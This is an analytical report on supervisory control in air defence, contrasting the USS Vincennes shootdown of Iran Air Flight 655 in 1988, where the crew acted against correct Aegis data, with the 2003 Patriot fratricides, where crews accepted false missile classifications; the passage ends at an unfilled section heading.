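# The USS Vincennes Shootdown and the 2003 Patriot Fratricides as Opposite Failures of Supervisory Control

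## Supervisory control in the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian small boats in the Persian Gulf, fired two missiles at an aircraft its crew mistook for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died. Aegis, the ship's radar, computer and missile system, had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft that answered radio queries with a code of the kind airliners use. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot ground-based missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Both times the Patriot computers had reported an incoming missile when there was none. The Vincennes crew acted against correct data, while the Patriot crews went along with false reports. Many people hope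 to make lethal machines safer by giving a person the final decision, and the two cases raise the question of when this prevents a mistake and when it causes one.

### What supervisory control means

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. The idea comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and was first meant for controlling machines at a distance. Someone who moves a remote robot arm through a long communication delay sees the result of each movement late, and so has to move a little, stop and wait. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, traces Sheridan's solution to the problem of controlling spacecraft. He proposed that people on the ground set the goals while a computer on board handled the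 moment-to-moment control. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* adds that the arrangement also helped without any delay, wherever the remote machine had to react faster than a distant operator could. Air defence needs supervisory control mostly for this faster reaction.

In the glossary of *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) described a supervisor as a person who "interprets what is happening with the aid of a computer" and gives the computer subgoals, which it then pursues automatically. He listed the supervisor's jobs as planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, discovering when it fails or finishes, intervening, and learning from experience. The supervisor both sees the world and acts on it through the computer, so a supervisor who misreads the display usually cannot check it by looking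 at the world directly.

Control ranges from manual, where people perform most or all of the task, to fully autonomous, where the machine's algorithms run everything and nobody can intervene. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, distinguishes two arrangements in between. People are "in the loop" when they keep selected key functions and make most of the decisions, and "on the loop" when the system runs by itself and they watch, ready to interrupt. Hawley uses the term "supervisory control" only for the on-the-loop arrangement.

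Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, had divided the range more finely, into ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves, at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the operator. An operator who does nothing therefore prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

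Sheridan defines supervisory control more broadly than Hawley does, and the Vincennes fits only Sheridan's definition. Her crew made every important decision themselves, so by Hawley's definitions they were in the loop. But nobody deciding whether to fire could see the aircraft, and nearly everything they knew about it had passed through a computer, a console and a colleague's voice. This report uses Sheridan's definition, under which both Aegis and Patriot are cases of supervisory control.

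### An engagement, step by step

An air defence engagement has seven steps: detect, track, classify, identify, decide, fire and, if necessary, abort. The machine does nearly all the work in the early steps.

The radar detects aircraft. The Vincennes's radar picked up Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles (87 km), just after take-off, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), from an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The computer then turns successive radar returns into a track, a numbered object whose position, course, speed and altitude the system keeps up to date. The operators notice new tracks and select the ones they want to follow, but do no plotting themselves.

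Patriot and Aegis differ in how they divide the work of classifying a track (deciding what sort of object it is) between software and crew. Patriot's software automatically sorts tracks into categories such as aircraft, tactical ballistic missile (a short-range missile on a high arc) and anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the air defence battery. Aegis in 1988 supplied measurements and left the crew to determine the type of aircraft, though they could not judge a contact's size from the radar.

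To identify an object, the crew must determine whose it is and whether it is hostile, which requires information from outside the radar. The Vincennes crew had the airline timetable and the position of the air corridors. They could look for radar emissions typical of a fighter, and they called the aircraft repeatedly on the military and international distress frequencies. In Hawley's outline of the Patriot cycle, crews must also add context to the radar data, but a ballistic missile arrives so fast that they may have very little time to do so.

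People then decide whether to fire by applying the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a unit may shoot. The captain of the Vincennes also sought the agreement of his superior, the task force commander, who was aboard another ship. The commander had no usable live data link and could not check the tactical picture himself, so his involvement added authority but no new evidence.

Firing a missile from the Vincennes took several human actions. The officer coordinating air defence gave the order "take" for the track, the missile system supervisor asked for confirmation and pressed a button marked "firing authorize", and the captain turned a key. These steps guard well against an accidental launch, but they don't check whether the crew have identified the target correctly. In some modes, Patriot can fire without any human action.

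Patriot operators can also abort a missile in flight, which is their last chance to correct a mistake and can be a short one. In the 1988 engagement, the Vincennes launched its first missile when the airliner was 10 nautical miles away, and the missile hit it at 8. Flying at about 383 knots, the Airbus covered those 2 nautical miles in roughly twenty seconds.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of how people and air defence systems work together, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that successive automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision, in roles they call "minimal but impossibly complex". The details of those roles are hard to establish from outside. Watts and Bode (2021) compiled open sources on 28 systems in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* and caution that many technical capabilities are not public. Outsiders also do not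 know for certain the rules of engagement under which people use these systems, and even the published inquiry into the Vincennes omits most of the rules that bound the ship's captain.

### What Aegis showed its operators

The crew of an Aegis cruiser fight from the combat information centre, a room of consoles and shared screens. The Vincennes had four large screens, each 42 inches square, on which the captain and his senior officers followed the battle. Tracks appeared as symbols, each with a line showing its direction and speed, over a map to which operators could add circles, borders and air lanes. A console operator could also attach a label of up to 24 characters to any track. A crew member had added the label "F-14" to Flight 655 in this way, and it appeared on the same screen as the radar's measurements.

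The large screens could not show altitude in real time. To see it, an operator had to "hook" (select) the track at a console and look at a small display called the character read-out. The U.S. Department of Defense's list of what the display contained includes track number, identity, grid position, course, speed, altitude, the identification codes received, tracking quality, bearing and range, but not rate of climb. An operator who wanted to know whether an aircraft was climbing or descending had to read the altitude, wait, and read it again. Most people in the room instead heard such information over internal voice circuits, on which people at many stations talked at once.

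The Aegis display also showed air corridors as single lines. Flight 655's corridor was 20 nautical miles wide, so an airliner well inside it could look as if it had strayed.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". He listed its strengths as long range, fast reaction, the ability to follow many tracks at once, and displays that combined sensor data with other information. Aegis was therefore "right" in 1988 only in the sense that it held the correct altitude, course, speed and code for Flight 655. It did not identify the aircraft as an airliner because no part of it was designed to do so.

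### Identification friend or foe

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Pilots and controllers say that the aircraft "squawks" the code. Of the answer modes, Modes I and II are military, while Mode III is used by both civil and military aircraft. A companion signal to Mode III, called Mode C, reports the aircraft's altitude. Mode IV is military and encrypted, which makes it by far the hardest to imitate.

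A valid encrypted reply is therefore strong evidence of a friend. The other outcomes are less conclusive. An aircraft that does not reply may be hostile, friendly with a broken transponder, or civilian with its transponder switched off. A Mode III reply suggests an airliner but does not prove it. The 1988 inquiry noted that Iranian military aircraft had replied in Modes I, II and III and sometimes flew along commercial routes. A Mode II reply points to a military aircraft, if it came from the aircraft the operator is looking at.

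On the Vincennes, an operator could receive an IFF reply from one aircraft while watching the symbol of another. The ship processed IFF in two ways. In the first, the computer sent the queries, matched the replies to tracks and showed them in the character read-out. For Flight 655 it showed only Mode III, code 6760, and a steadily rising altitude from the aircraft's transponder, which matched the climb on the ship's radar. In the second, an operator queried an aircraft directly through a separate box, the remote control indicator. The box accepted replies only from a chosen band of distance, the range gate. The gate did not follow the hooked track, so the operator had to move it by hand. An operator who selected an aircraft over an airfield and then left the gate alone would still be receiving replies from around the airfield a minute later, when the aircraft's symbol was many miles away.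 Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far, even from aircraft parked on the ground. The inquiry concluded that the military code the crew attributed to Flight 655 probably reached them in this way.

### Patriot's modes and levels of command

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if a person authorizes it (level 5 on the ten-level scale). In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it (level 6). Hawley and colleagues describe switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode as trading control, Sheridan's term for handing a task over to the computer rather than sharing it.

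Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles. Safeguard's designers meant it to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where very little is friendly or ambiguous. Patriot works lower down, among airliners and allied jets, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, units were instructed not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles come in too quickly for a person to work through each stage of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley's main complaint about the mode is that it has few points at which operators can influence an engagement short of halting it.

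Whether a Patriot battery can fire depends on the status of its launchers as well as its mode, because a launcher on standby does not fire in any mode. If a battery is in automatic mode and its computer holds a track that it classifies as a ballistic missile, an order to bring the launchers from standby to ready is in effect an order to shoot. The person giving the order may not realize this, as happened before the loss of the F-18.

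Patriot command runs through three levels. A battery's crew sit in its engagement control station, with the radar picture and the launch controls. Above them, a battalion headquarters, whose staff include an officer called the tactical director, coordinates several batteries. The authority to engage normally comes from the Air Force, which controls the airspace. In the 2003 war there was an exception for self-defence, so a battery that appeared to be facing an anti-radiation missile could fire without asking. The computer's classification therefore affected how many people had to agree before a launch, and an aircraft wrongly classified as a missile would escape some of the checks that protected aircraft.

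### Wrong override and wrong acceptance

Set what the system indicates against what the person does with it, and there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person follows the system | Person departs from the system |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Correct outcome | Wrong override |
| **System wrong** | Wrong acceptance | Correct rescue |

The argument for giving a person the final decision rests on the bottom right cell, where the machine errs and someone catches the error. The same freedom to override the machine makes possible the wrong override in the top right cell, where a person acts against what the system correctly shows. The shooting down of Flight 655 is the standard example. Fogarty's inquiry cautiously supports this classification, concluding that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The example does not fit exactly, because Aegis made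 no recommendation and the crew acted against its readings.

Wrong acceptance, or "rubber-stamping", happens when a person goes along with a system's mistake. Psychologists often explain it by automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's output that leads people to stop checking it. Patriot fits this category more neatly than Aegis because its software issues a classification that the crew can accept or question. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize the shot, but in automatic mode, with the launchers ready, an operator can accept the classification by not intervening before the system fires.

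## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, 3 July 1988

Flight 655 was in the air for seven minutes. The crew of the Vincennes interpreted the plane's behavior in light of a year of attacks on ships in the Gulf and a gun battle the crew had begun four minutes before it took off.

### The tanker war and the Stark

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and from 1984 both attacked merchant ships. Iraq wanted to cut Iran's oil revenue, and Iran attacked tankers in return, partly to stop supplies from reaching Iraq. The US Department of Defense inquiry counted 88 Iranian attacks on ships in 1987. That year the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers sailing under the American flag.

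On 17 May 1987 the Iraqi air force attacked an American frigate, USS Stark, by mistake. The attack changed what the Navy expected of its captains. Revised rules of engagement made clear that they did not have to wait to be shot at, and Admiral Crowe, in his endorsement of the inquiry, wrote of their "unambiguous responsibility to protect their units and people". A standing order for US ships in the region contained the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the Vincennes captain's reasons for firing.

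The orders also made it hard for an aircraft to look harmless. A paragraph from September 1986 named a suicide attack as the most serious threat and warned that it would most likely come from a boat or aircraft that behaved normally until the last moment. Another order told crews to label every track that came out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The rules required crews to positively identify an aircraft before engaging it, unless it showed hostile intent. If an aircraft kept coming after a warning and the captain judged that an attack was imminent, he could fire.

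In April 1988 the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck an Iranian mine, and on 18 April the US Navy retaliated by attacking two Iranian oil platforms. Iranian ships and aircraft joined the fight, among them eleven F-4 fighters from the airfield at Bandar Abbas. The crew of USS Wainwright fired at and damaged an F-4 that ignored repeated warnings and kept closing. Most of that day's fighting took place in the waters where the Vincennes shot down Flight 655 eleven weeks later.

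Bandar Abbas was both a civil airport and a military airfield. On 25 June Iran moved at least one F-14 there, and possibly three, and F-14s flew a patrol from the airfield every day up to 2 July. The United States had supplied these fighters to Iran before the Shah fell. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, reports that no intelligence showed Iran had fitted its F-14s with anti-ship missiles. But the Iranians had adapted other American aircraft in unexpected ways, and US analysts thought they might have done so with the F-14. On 2 July the crew of the cruiser USS Halsey warned an F-14 away. Intelligence reports had predicted some kind of unusual attack over the weekend of 4 July.

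American crews had much less practice with airliners. In the month before the shootdown they made 150 radio challenges to aircraft in the Gulf, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial flights. Commercial flights were common, with at least 1,775 passing through Oman's control centre alone in one week of July. Most were easy to recognise because they flew high and came from countries that were not at war, but Flight 655 was low and came from Iran. The task force first sent its ships an airline timetable on 28 June, five days before the shootdown.

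### The gun battle

Times marked Z are Greenwich Mean Time; 0647Z was 10:17 a.m. in Iran. At about 0330Z on 3 July the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw seven armed Iranian speedboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship, and they soon counted thirteen. The Vincennes went north to investigate, with her helicopter flying ahead. At 0615Z the helicopter's crew reported that one group of boats had fired at them. They had seen flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. Cox thinks the boats' crews probably fired as a warning.

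Captain William Rogers of the Vincennes took both ships towards the boats at high speed. Two of the boats turned towards him, which he read as the start of an attack, and at 0639Z he asked for permission to fire. The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, aboard his flagship in Bahrain, first asked whether the boats were leaving. The Vincennes's crew replied that they were closing. Both ships opened fire at 0643Z, having crossed into Iranian territorial waters during the chase. Cox writes that Less did not know they had crossed, and the Pentagon's first public version of the inquiry left out the crossing.

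Both ships kept firing until well after the airliner had gone down, so the crew made every decision about it during the gun battle. At 0650Z a shell jammed in the Vincennes's forward gun. To bring the after gun to bear, the officer directing the surface fight ordered 30 degrees of rudder at 30 knots, and the ship heeled so sharply that books and loose equipment fell from the consoles in the combat information centre. Rogers considered the boats the more immediate danger, so he kept his own screen and console on them and left the air picture to a highly trusted officer at the next position. That officer also had to report on both fights to Less by radio.

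An Iranian P-3 patrol plane was also flying 62 nautical miles to the west, on a course that the Americans thought would suit an aircraft finding targets for an attacker.

### 0647Z to 0650Z: the aircraft becomes an F-14

At 0647Z the Vincennes's radar detected Flight 655 at 47 miles, 900 feet above the runway at Bandar Abbas. The flight had taken off 27 minutes late. Its transponder was already answering in Mode III with code 6760, which the control tower had told the pilot to set before take-off. As the flight crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", the standard label for anything coming out of Iran. At least seven crew members selected it on their consoles within the minute.

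Several of them believed they also heard a report of Iranian fighters taking off, and that it came from the compartment where the ship's signals intelligence staff worked. The man on duty there denied making it. Fogarty concluded that the report probably did come from there, but that it hardly mattered because the others believed it had.

At 0648Z the aircraft was at 44 miles and 2,500 feet. The identification supervisor, who was responsible for working out what each track was, searched the airline timetable but missed the flight, which was listed for 0620Z. Cox attributes this to the dark room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. Meanwhile, the Vincennes and the frigate USS Sides, some 18 miles away, had each given the aircraft a track number. The system kept the number from Sides, 4131, and dropped the Vincennes's, 4474. Some later accounts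 blame this change for the worst of the errors that followed.

*0649Z.* At 40 miles an operator on the Vincennes sent the first radio warning.

At 0650Z the aircraft was 34 miles away at 6,160 feet. At about this time the identification supervisor saw a Mode III code, which he read as 6675, and Mode II code 1100 on his remote control indicator, the box used for direct queries. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that Mode II code, and he announced a possible F-14 to all stations over the internal voice circuit. The officer in charge of the air picture told Less that an Iranian F-14 was inbound at 32 miles and had ignored a warning. About three minutes after the aircraft was detected, another operator labeled it "F-14" on the large screen.

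Fogarty attributed the Mode II reading to the range gate, which the supervisor had to move by hand. The supervisor had selected Flight 655 as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the gate stayed on Bandar Abbas.

A duct, a layer of air that traps radio waves and carries them along the surface, could have carried a reply from the ground to the ship. The duct reached up to about 485 feet that morning, and the inquiry's technical advisers confirmed that it was greatly extending the range of the ship's radar. Fogarty named three types of aircraft on the airfield that could have sent the reply, the F-14, the F-4 and the C-130 transport. He also noted that a C-130 took off while the missiles were being fired, replying in Mode I with code 11, which an operator might confuse with Mode II, code 1100. That aircraft took off too late to explain a reading at 0650Z, though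 it may have affected what some of the crew later remembered.

The inquiry could not establish which aircraft had sent the Mode II reply, so the airfield explanation is likely but unconfirmed. The evidence that the reply did not come from Flight 655 is much stronger. The ship's automatic queries drew only Mode III replies from the airliner throughout its flight. Operators aboard USS Sides also read Mode III codes close to 6760, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with a Mode II transponder.

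The tactical information coordinator on the Vincennes, who helped maintain the air picture, came close to finding the mistake. After he heard about the Mode II reading, he queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. This could have made him doubt the first reading, but it did not strictly contradict it, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. A minute later he reported the aircraft to the carrier USS Forrestal as an F-14.

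### 0651Z: the warnings and "possible COMAIR"

When the aircraft was 28 miles away, the Vincennes's crew told Less that they intended to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away, and asked whether he agreed. He did, but told them to warn it first.

By Fogarty's count the aircraft received nine warnings, five on the military distress frequency and four on the international one. The last international call came from Sides, and operators on the Vincennes made the rest. Cox counts seven military and three international calls. The British frigate HMS Beaver, about 75 miles away, recorded the calls on the international frequency, which confirms that the warnings went out. Nobody answered, and this weighed heavily with Rogers and Less. An attacking pilot would keep silent, but an airline pilot might too, for reasons the Navy partly knew.

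The calls on the military frequency had almost no chance of an answer. The task force had told newly arrived ships in its briefing that commercial aircraft would not reply on it. On the international distress frequency, the operators on the Vincennes addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave its course and speed, but no flight number. Fogarty concluded that such calls did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship was addressing. He also thought that the airliner's crew were probably not listening to that frequency, since they were busy with the climb and talking to two control centres.

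The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, found in its own investigation that only one request for identification was specifically coded for the airliner, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. This was probably the call from the Sides, whose operator quoted the transponder code. The investigators also found that the Vincennes had no means of hearing the airliner's conversations with air traffic controllers, which might have helped her crew identify it. The Navy kept the ship's only radio that could receive civil frequencies tuned to the distress channel, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour or more.

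Flight 655's silence looked worse to the Vincennes crew because an Iranian patrol plane to the west had recently answered them. At 0648Z an operator had called the plane as "Iranian P-3", giving its course and speed, and its crew had replied that they were on a search mission and would stay clear. But the P-3's crew were flying a military aircraft, listening to military channels, and heard their aircraft type named.

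Each warning also contained correct figures that an operator had taken from the system. The warnings gave an altitude of 4,000 feet at 0649Z, 7,000 at 0651Z, and 9,000 and then 10,000 at 0652Z. Anyone in the room who followed them could have known that the aircraft was climbing.

At about 0651Z one officer saw the aircraft's altitude rising slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to Rogers and the officer in charge of the air picture. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody followed up, and according to Admiral Crowe no one else in the room questioned the F-14 identification. The officer's call was a guess, and it conflicted with a label on the screen and a transponder code that several people thought they had seen. The large screens did not show altitude, so only repeated readings at a console could have settled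 the question.

### The judgement aboard USS Sides

The crew of the frigate Sides, which had older and simpler equipment than the Vincennes, were watching the same aircraft. At about 0648Z her duty officer had a fire-control radar locked onto it. Military aircraft usually carry a receiver that warns the pilot of this kind of radar, which guides missiles, but the aircraft did not react. The ship's receivers picked up no fighter radar. At 0651Z one of her operators read an altitude of 7,000 feet and a Mode III code and concluded that the track was a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for the regular Iranian airliner across the Gulf. He and a colleague recalled telling the duty officer, who did not recall hearing it. Another man aboard described growing excitement, and yelling, about a commercial aircraft.

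The captain of Sides, Commander David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the P-3. Cox writes that Carlson had decided the aircraft was an airliner but did not say so by radio because he assumed the Aegis ship had a better picture than he did. Fogarty's narrower finding, based on testimony given within weeks, was that Carlson judged the aircraft "a non-threat" because of how far from Sides it would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions, and precedent. The F-14's limitations would matter only if Carlson still thought the aircraft might be an F-14. Judging that it was no danger to his own ship was also easier than identifying it, since it was not heading for Sides.

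Still, the men on the Sides reached a better judgement than those on the Vincennes from much the same evidence, and some of them identified the aircraft correctly. They were not in a gun battle and had not seen a Mode II code themselves. Their conclusion never reached Rogers, who had received tactical control of the Sides at 0651Z.

### 0652Z and 0653Z: the climb and the reported descent

Rogers had said he would fire at 20 miles, but he held back at that range because his ship had detected no radar emissions from the supposed fighter. He instead ordered his crew to illuminate it with fire-control radar. The data tapes indicate that nobody managed to do this in time. The missile system supervisor pressed the button to request a radar more than twenty times between 0652Z and 0654Z, but the computer would not assign one until the officer coordinating air defence had authorised it. That officer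 pressed the wrong sequence of buttons, and the system assigned a radar only after Rogers had turned the firing key.

If the crew had succeeded in illuminating the aircraft and it had not reacted, as it had not reacted to Sides, Rogers would have had one more reason to doubt that it was a fighter. The officer in charge of the air picture recalled that the aircraft did respond, and that it appeared to veer towards the Montgomery after the order to illuminate it. The system recorded no such turn, only a course within a degree or two of 210 degrees from 0651Z until the missiles struck.

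At 0653Z the aircraft was 16 miles away at 11,230 feet, flying at 371 knots. The operator on Sides made the last call on the international frequency. Rogers received correct altitudes until about 0653:45Z, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending. He used every gap on the voice circuit to repeat its range and altitude, because he feared that the surface battle was making the others forget the aircraft, and towards the end he was shouting. Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending, gaining speed and heading for the ship.

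The coordinator's own console would have shown the altitude rising. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested scenario fulfilment, in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit the situation they believe they are in, though Fogarty also allowed that the coordinator might have read the wrong figure. Three other men supported the coordinator's account, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached it independently. At least one of them had no way of checking it, because his console did not display altitude.

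The officer beside Rogers passed the reports on without looking at the read-out in front of him. He had worked with these men and thought them reliable. He testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". In the terms of the previous section, he overrode the system without knowing it, since he never compared what he heard with the system's data.

### What the system held and what the crew reported

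The Vincennes recorded its radar and computer data on magnetic tape, and within two days a courier had taken the tapes to a naval laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia. Analysts there reconstructed the aircraft's flight and the buttons that operators had pressed. They could not reconstruct what Rogers and the senior officers around him had done at their consoles, because the system did not preserve those actions. The head of the laboratory's Aegis office said that the data were as good as any his analysts had worked with. The table compares the recorded values for the last minute with those in the crew's report on the evening of the shootdown.

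| | Recorded by the system | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760; no Mode II | Mode II, code 1100; Mode III, code 6675 |
| Altitude | Climbing through about 12,000 feet | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Course | About 211 degrees | 185 degrees |

Every difference between the crew's account and the recorded data, including the difference in course, made the aircraft look more like an attacker. The crew's heading of 185 degrees, from the position they gave, points straight at the ship. On the recorded course, the airliner would have passed between three and four miles from the ship. Rogers believed that the aircraft was on a constant bearing, the classic sign of a collision course. This was true until about 0651Z, when the recorded bearing was still close to 025 degrees, but by the time of the launch it had swung to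 010.

Several operators remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and one testified, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." The figure probably comes from a reading taken after the explosion, because the airliner passed through that altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. That would not explain why the coordinator was reporting a descent before the explosion.

The crew's version also became the first public one. Crowe told reporters that the aircraft had been flying at more than 500 miles per hour (445 knots), diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its air corridor, and sending electronic signals that marked it as an F-14. After Fogarty's report appeared, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, compared these claims with his findings and showed that all four were wrong. The aircraft had stayed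 inside the corridor throughout, a little over three miles west of the centre line.

### The order to fire

Rogers first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to shoot it down. At the end, he had in mind that an aircraft could fire Iran's television-guided Maverick missiles from as far as 13 miles, and that his own defences became less effective against an aircraft inside 10 miles. At the start of 0654Z the aircraft was 12 miles away, so an attacker with a Maverick could already have fired.

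The captain turned the firing key at 0654:05Z, when the aircraft was between 11 and 12 miles away. The officer coordinating air defence was still responding to prompts to select a weapon, and he pressed the correct button three seconds later. An operator was sending another warning on the military frequency, and the recording includes voices calling for the Standard missile, the ship's anti-aircraft weapon. During the same minute, the airliner's pilot made a routine position report to Bandar Abbas, saying he was leaving 12,000 feet.

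The first missile left the ship at 0654:22Z and the second a second later. An operator was just starting another call on the international frequency, and the tape of that frequency picked up the sound of the launch. At 0654:43Z the first missile hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the Vincennes, and the second followed almost at once. One struck a wing and the other the tail, according to Cox, and the aircraft broke up in the air. The captain of the Montgomery, on the wing of his bridge, watched it fall.

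The Vincennes kept fighting the boats until 0703Z, and at 0719Z it reported that it had shot down an F-14. By then the Iranian boats had broken off and headed for the wreckage. The Vincennes offered to help but got no reply. Later that day the task force learned that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai.

Iran later told the International Court of Justice that the airliner was in Iranian airspace, over Iran's waters, when the missiles hit it. The passengers and crew came from six countries. *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*, an entry in the Aviation Safety Network's accident database, lists all 290 people on board as dead.

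## The 1988 inquiries and the dispute over crew, displays and captain

Rear Admiral Fogarty signed his report on 28 July 1988. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, endorsed it on 5 August and Admiral Crowe on 18 August, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved it the next day. None of them doubted the tapes, which showed a climbing aircraft that had sent only a Mode III code. They also agreed that Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him. But they disagreed about how much the crew's errors had mattered, and so about whether Rogers would have held his fire if the crew had read their consoles correctly.

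### Three opinions on the same evidence

Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently and that a captain who relied on its data alone "might not have engaged". He still found no negligence and recommended no discipline. The U.S. Department of Defense report lists the sixteen considerations he identified behind Rogers's decision. The tapes contradicted four of them, namely that the aircraft had veered, was descending, was sending a Mode II code and was moving into an attack position. A fifth, the constant bearing, was no longer true by the time Rogers fired. The other eleven remained valid. For example, the aircraft had left an airfield that fighters used and flown towards the ship without answering, Iranian fighters had flown during the April battle, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Reading the consoles perfectly would therefore have removed the most alarming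 evidence but left most of the considerations in place, which is probably why Fogarty wrote "might".

Crist gave the crew's errors more weight. He thought the identification supervisor's announcement of an F-14 had become a "positive, authoritative identification" that everyone in the air defence team then relied on. He criticised the officer beside Rogers most, for passing on an unchecked report that the aircraft was descending. Crist thought this last report "may have been pivotal", and he gave the officer a letter of censure.

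He also traced part of the problem to a decision Rogers had made before the ship reached the Gulf. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to the seat next to him, and a less experienced man who had not completed his formal qualification took over coordinating the ship's air defence. Fogarty found that the change had left the new coordinator working largely as a console operator. The more experienced officer had to advise the captain, manage the air picture for the whole force and talk to Admiral Less by radio. As a result, there was no second officer who might have checked the reports. Crist did not blame Rogers for this, because the arrangement had worked in training.

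Crowe judged that none of the errors was critical on its own. Without the Mode II reading, the aircraft would have kept its first label, which he gave as "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have done the same things. An attacker could send a civil code or no code at all, as the Iranian F-4s had done on 18 April. Being inside an air corridor proved little, since corridors covered more than half the Gulf. Crowe estimated that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first false report of a descent and the decision to fire, and he noted that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. Rogers himself had testified that the descent was one piece of information among many. Crowe concluded that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gun battle until someone proved otherwise, and "The proof never came." At the press conference on the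 findings, he said that even together the mistakes did not decisively change the picture, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

Crowe and Fogarty were answering different questions. Crowe mostly considered correcting one error at a time, and plausibly no single correction would have saved the airliner. Fogarty imagined a captain who had received none of the false reports. That captain would have seen an aircraft climbing steadily through 12,000 feet, flying slower than an attacking fighter might, and sending a civil code. Rogers had also shown that he would wait for better evidence, since he let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point because his ship detected no radar emissions from it. The report of a descent reached him just before he fired, which supports Crist's view. But the aircraft was also coming inside the range at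 which Rogers thought his missiles would start to lose their effect, so the timing doesn't show which of the two prompted him to fire.

Carlucci withdrew Crist's letter after Crowe argued that such a letter is supposed to be a private lesson, which was impossible after so much publicity. Carlucci told reporters that the inquiry had found the crew's mistakes were not critical and involved no "culpability or negligence". He also spoke of a "sense of inexorability" about the engagement, according to the same newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

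Some people in Washington suspected the Navy of blaming the crew to protect the Aegis system. Before the report came out, Time quoted a congressional aide as saying, "The Navy has to protect the Aegis." The Navy did have a motive, since its carrier groups depended on the system. But the crew of the Sides, a ship without Aegis, had also seen the aircraft climb and read its civil code, so the central finding did not rest on the Vincennes's tapes alone. Fogarty and Crowe also both asked for changes to the Aegis displays, which they had no reason to do if they were trying to shield the system from all criticism.

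### Whether an automatic Aegis would have fired

Fogarty's "might not have engaged" refers to a captain who trusts his data. It does not mean that Aegis would have held its fire if the crew had left the decision to the computer. The computer could make that decision. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reprints a manufacturer's description from 1991 in which the command and decision computers issued automatic engagement orders "when authorized by doctrine", meaning a set of conditions that the crew choose and load in advance.

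Whether the computer would have fired therefore depends on the conditions the crew gave it. It would not have fired if they had told it to engage any track that sent the F-14's Mode II code or descended towards the ship, because Flight 655 did neither. But even a perfectly accurate computer would have shot down Flight 655 if they had told it to engage any track labelled "unknown assumed enemy" that closed to within 12 miles without showing a friendly code. Crews were already under a standing order to put that label on everything that came out of Iran.

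Fogarty's analysts studied which doctrine the crew had loaded, but the Pentagon left that section blank in the released report. The report does show that the ship's one working close-in gun, a last defence against missiles, was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. The crew had therefore deliberately stopped an automatic defence from shooting. This was a sensible precaution near a busy air lane, and it does not support the idea that a more automatic ship would have been safer.

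### The case for scenario fulfilment

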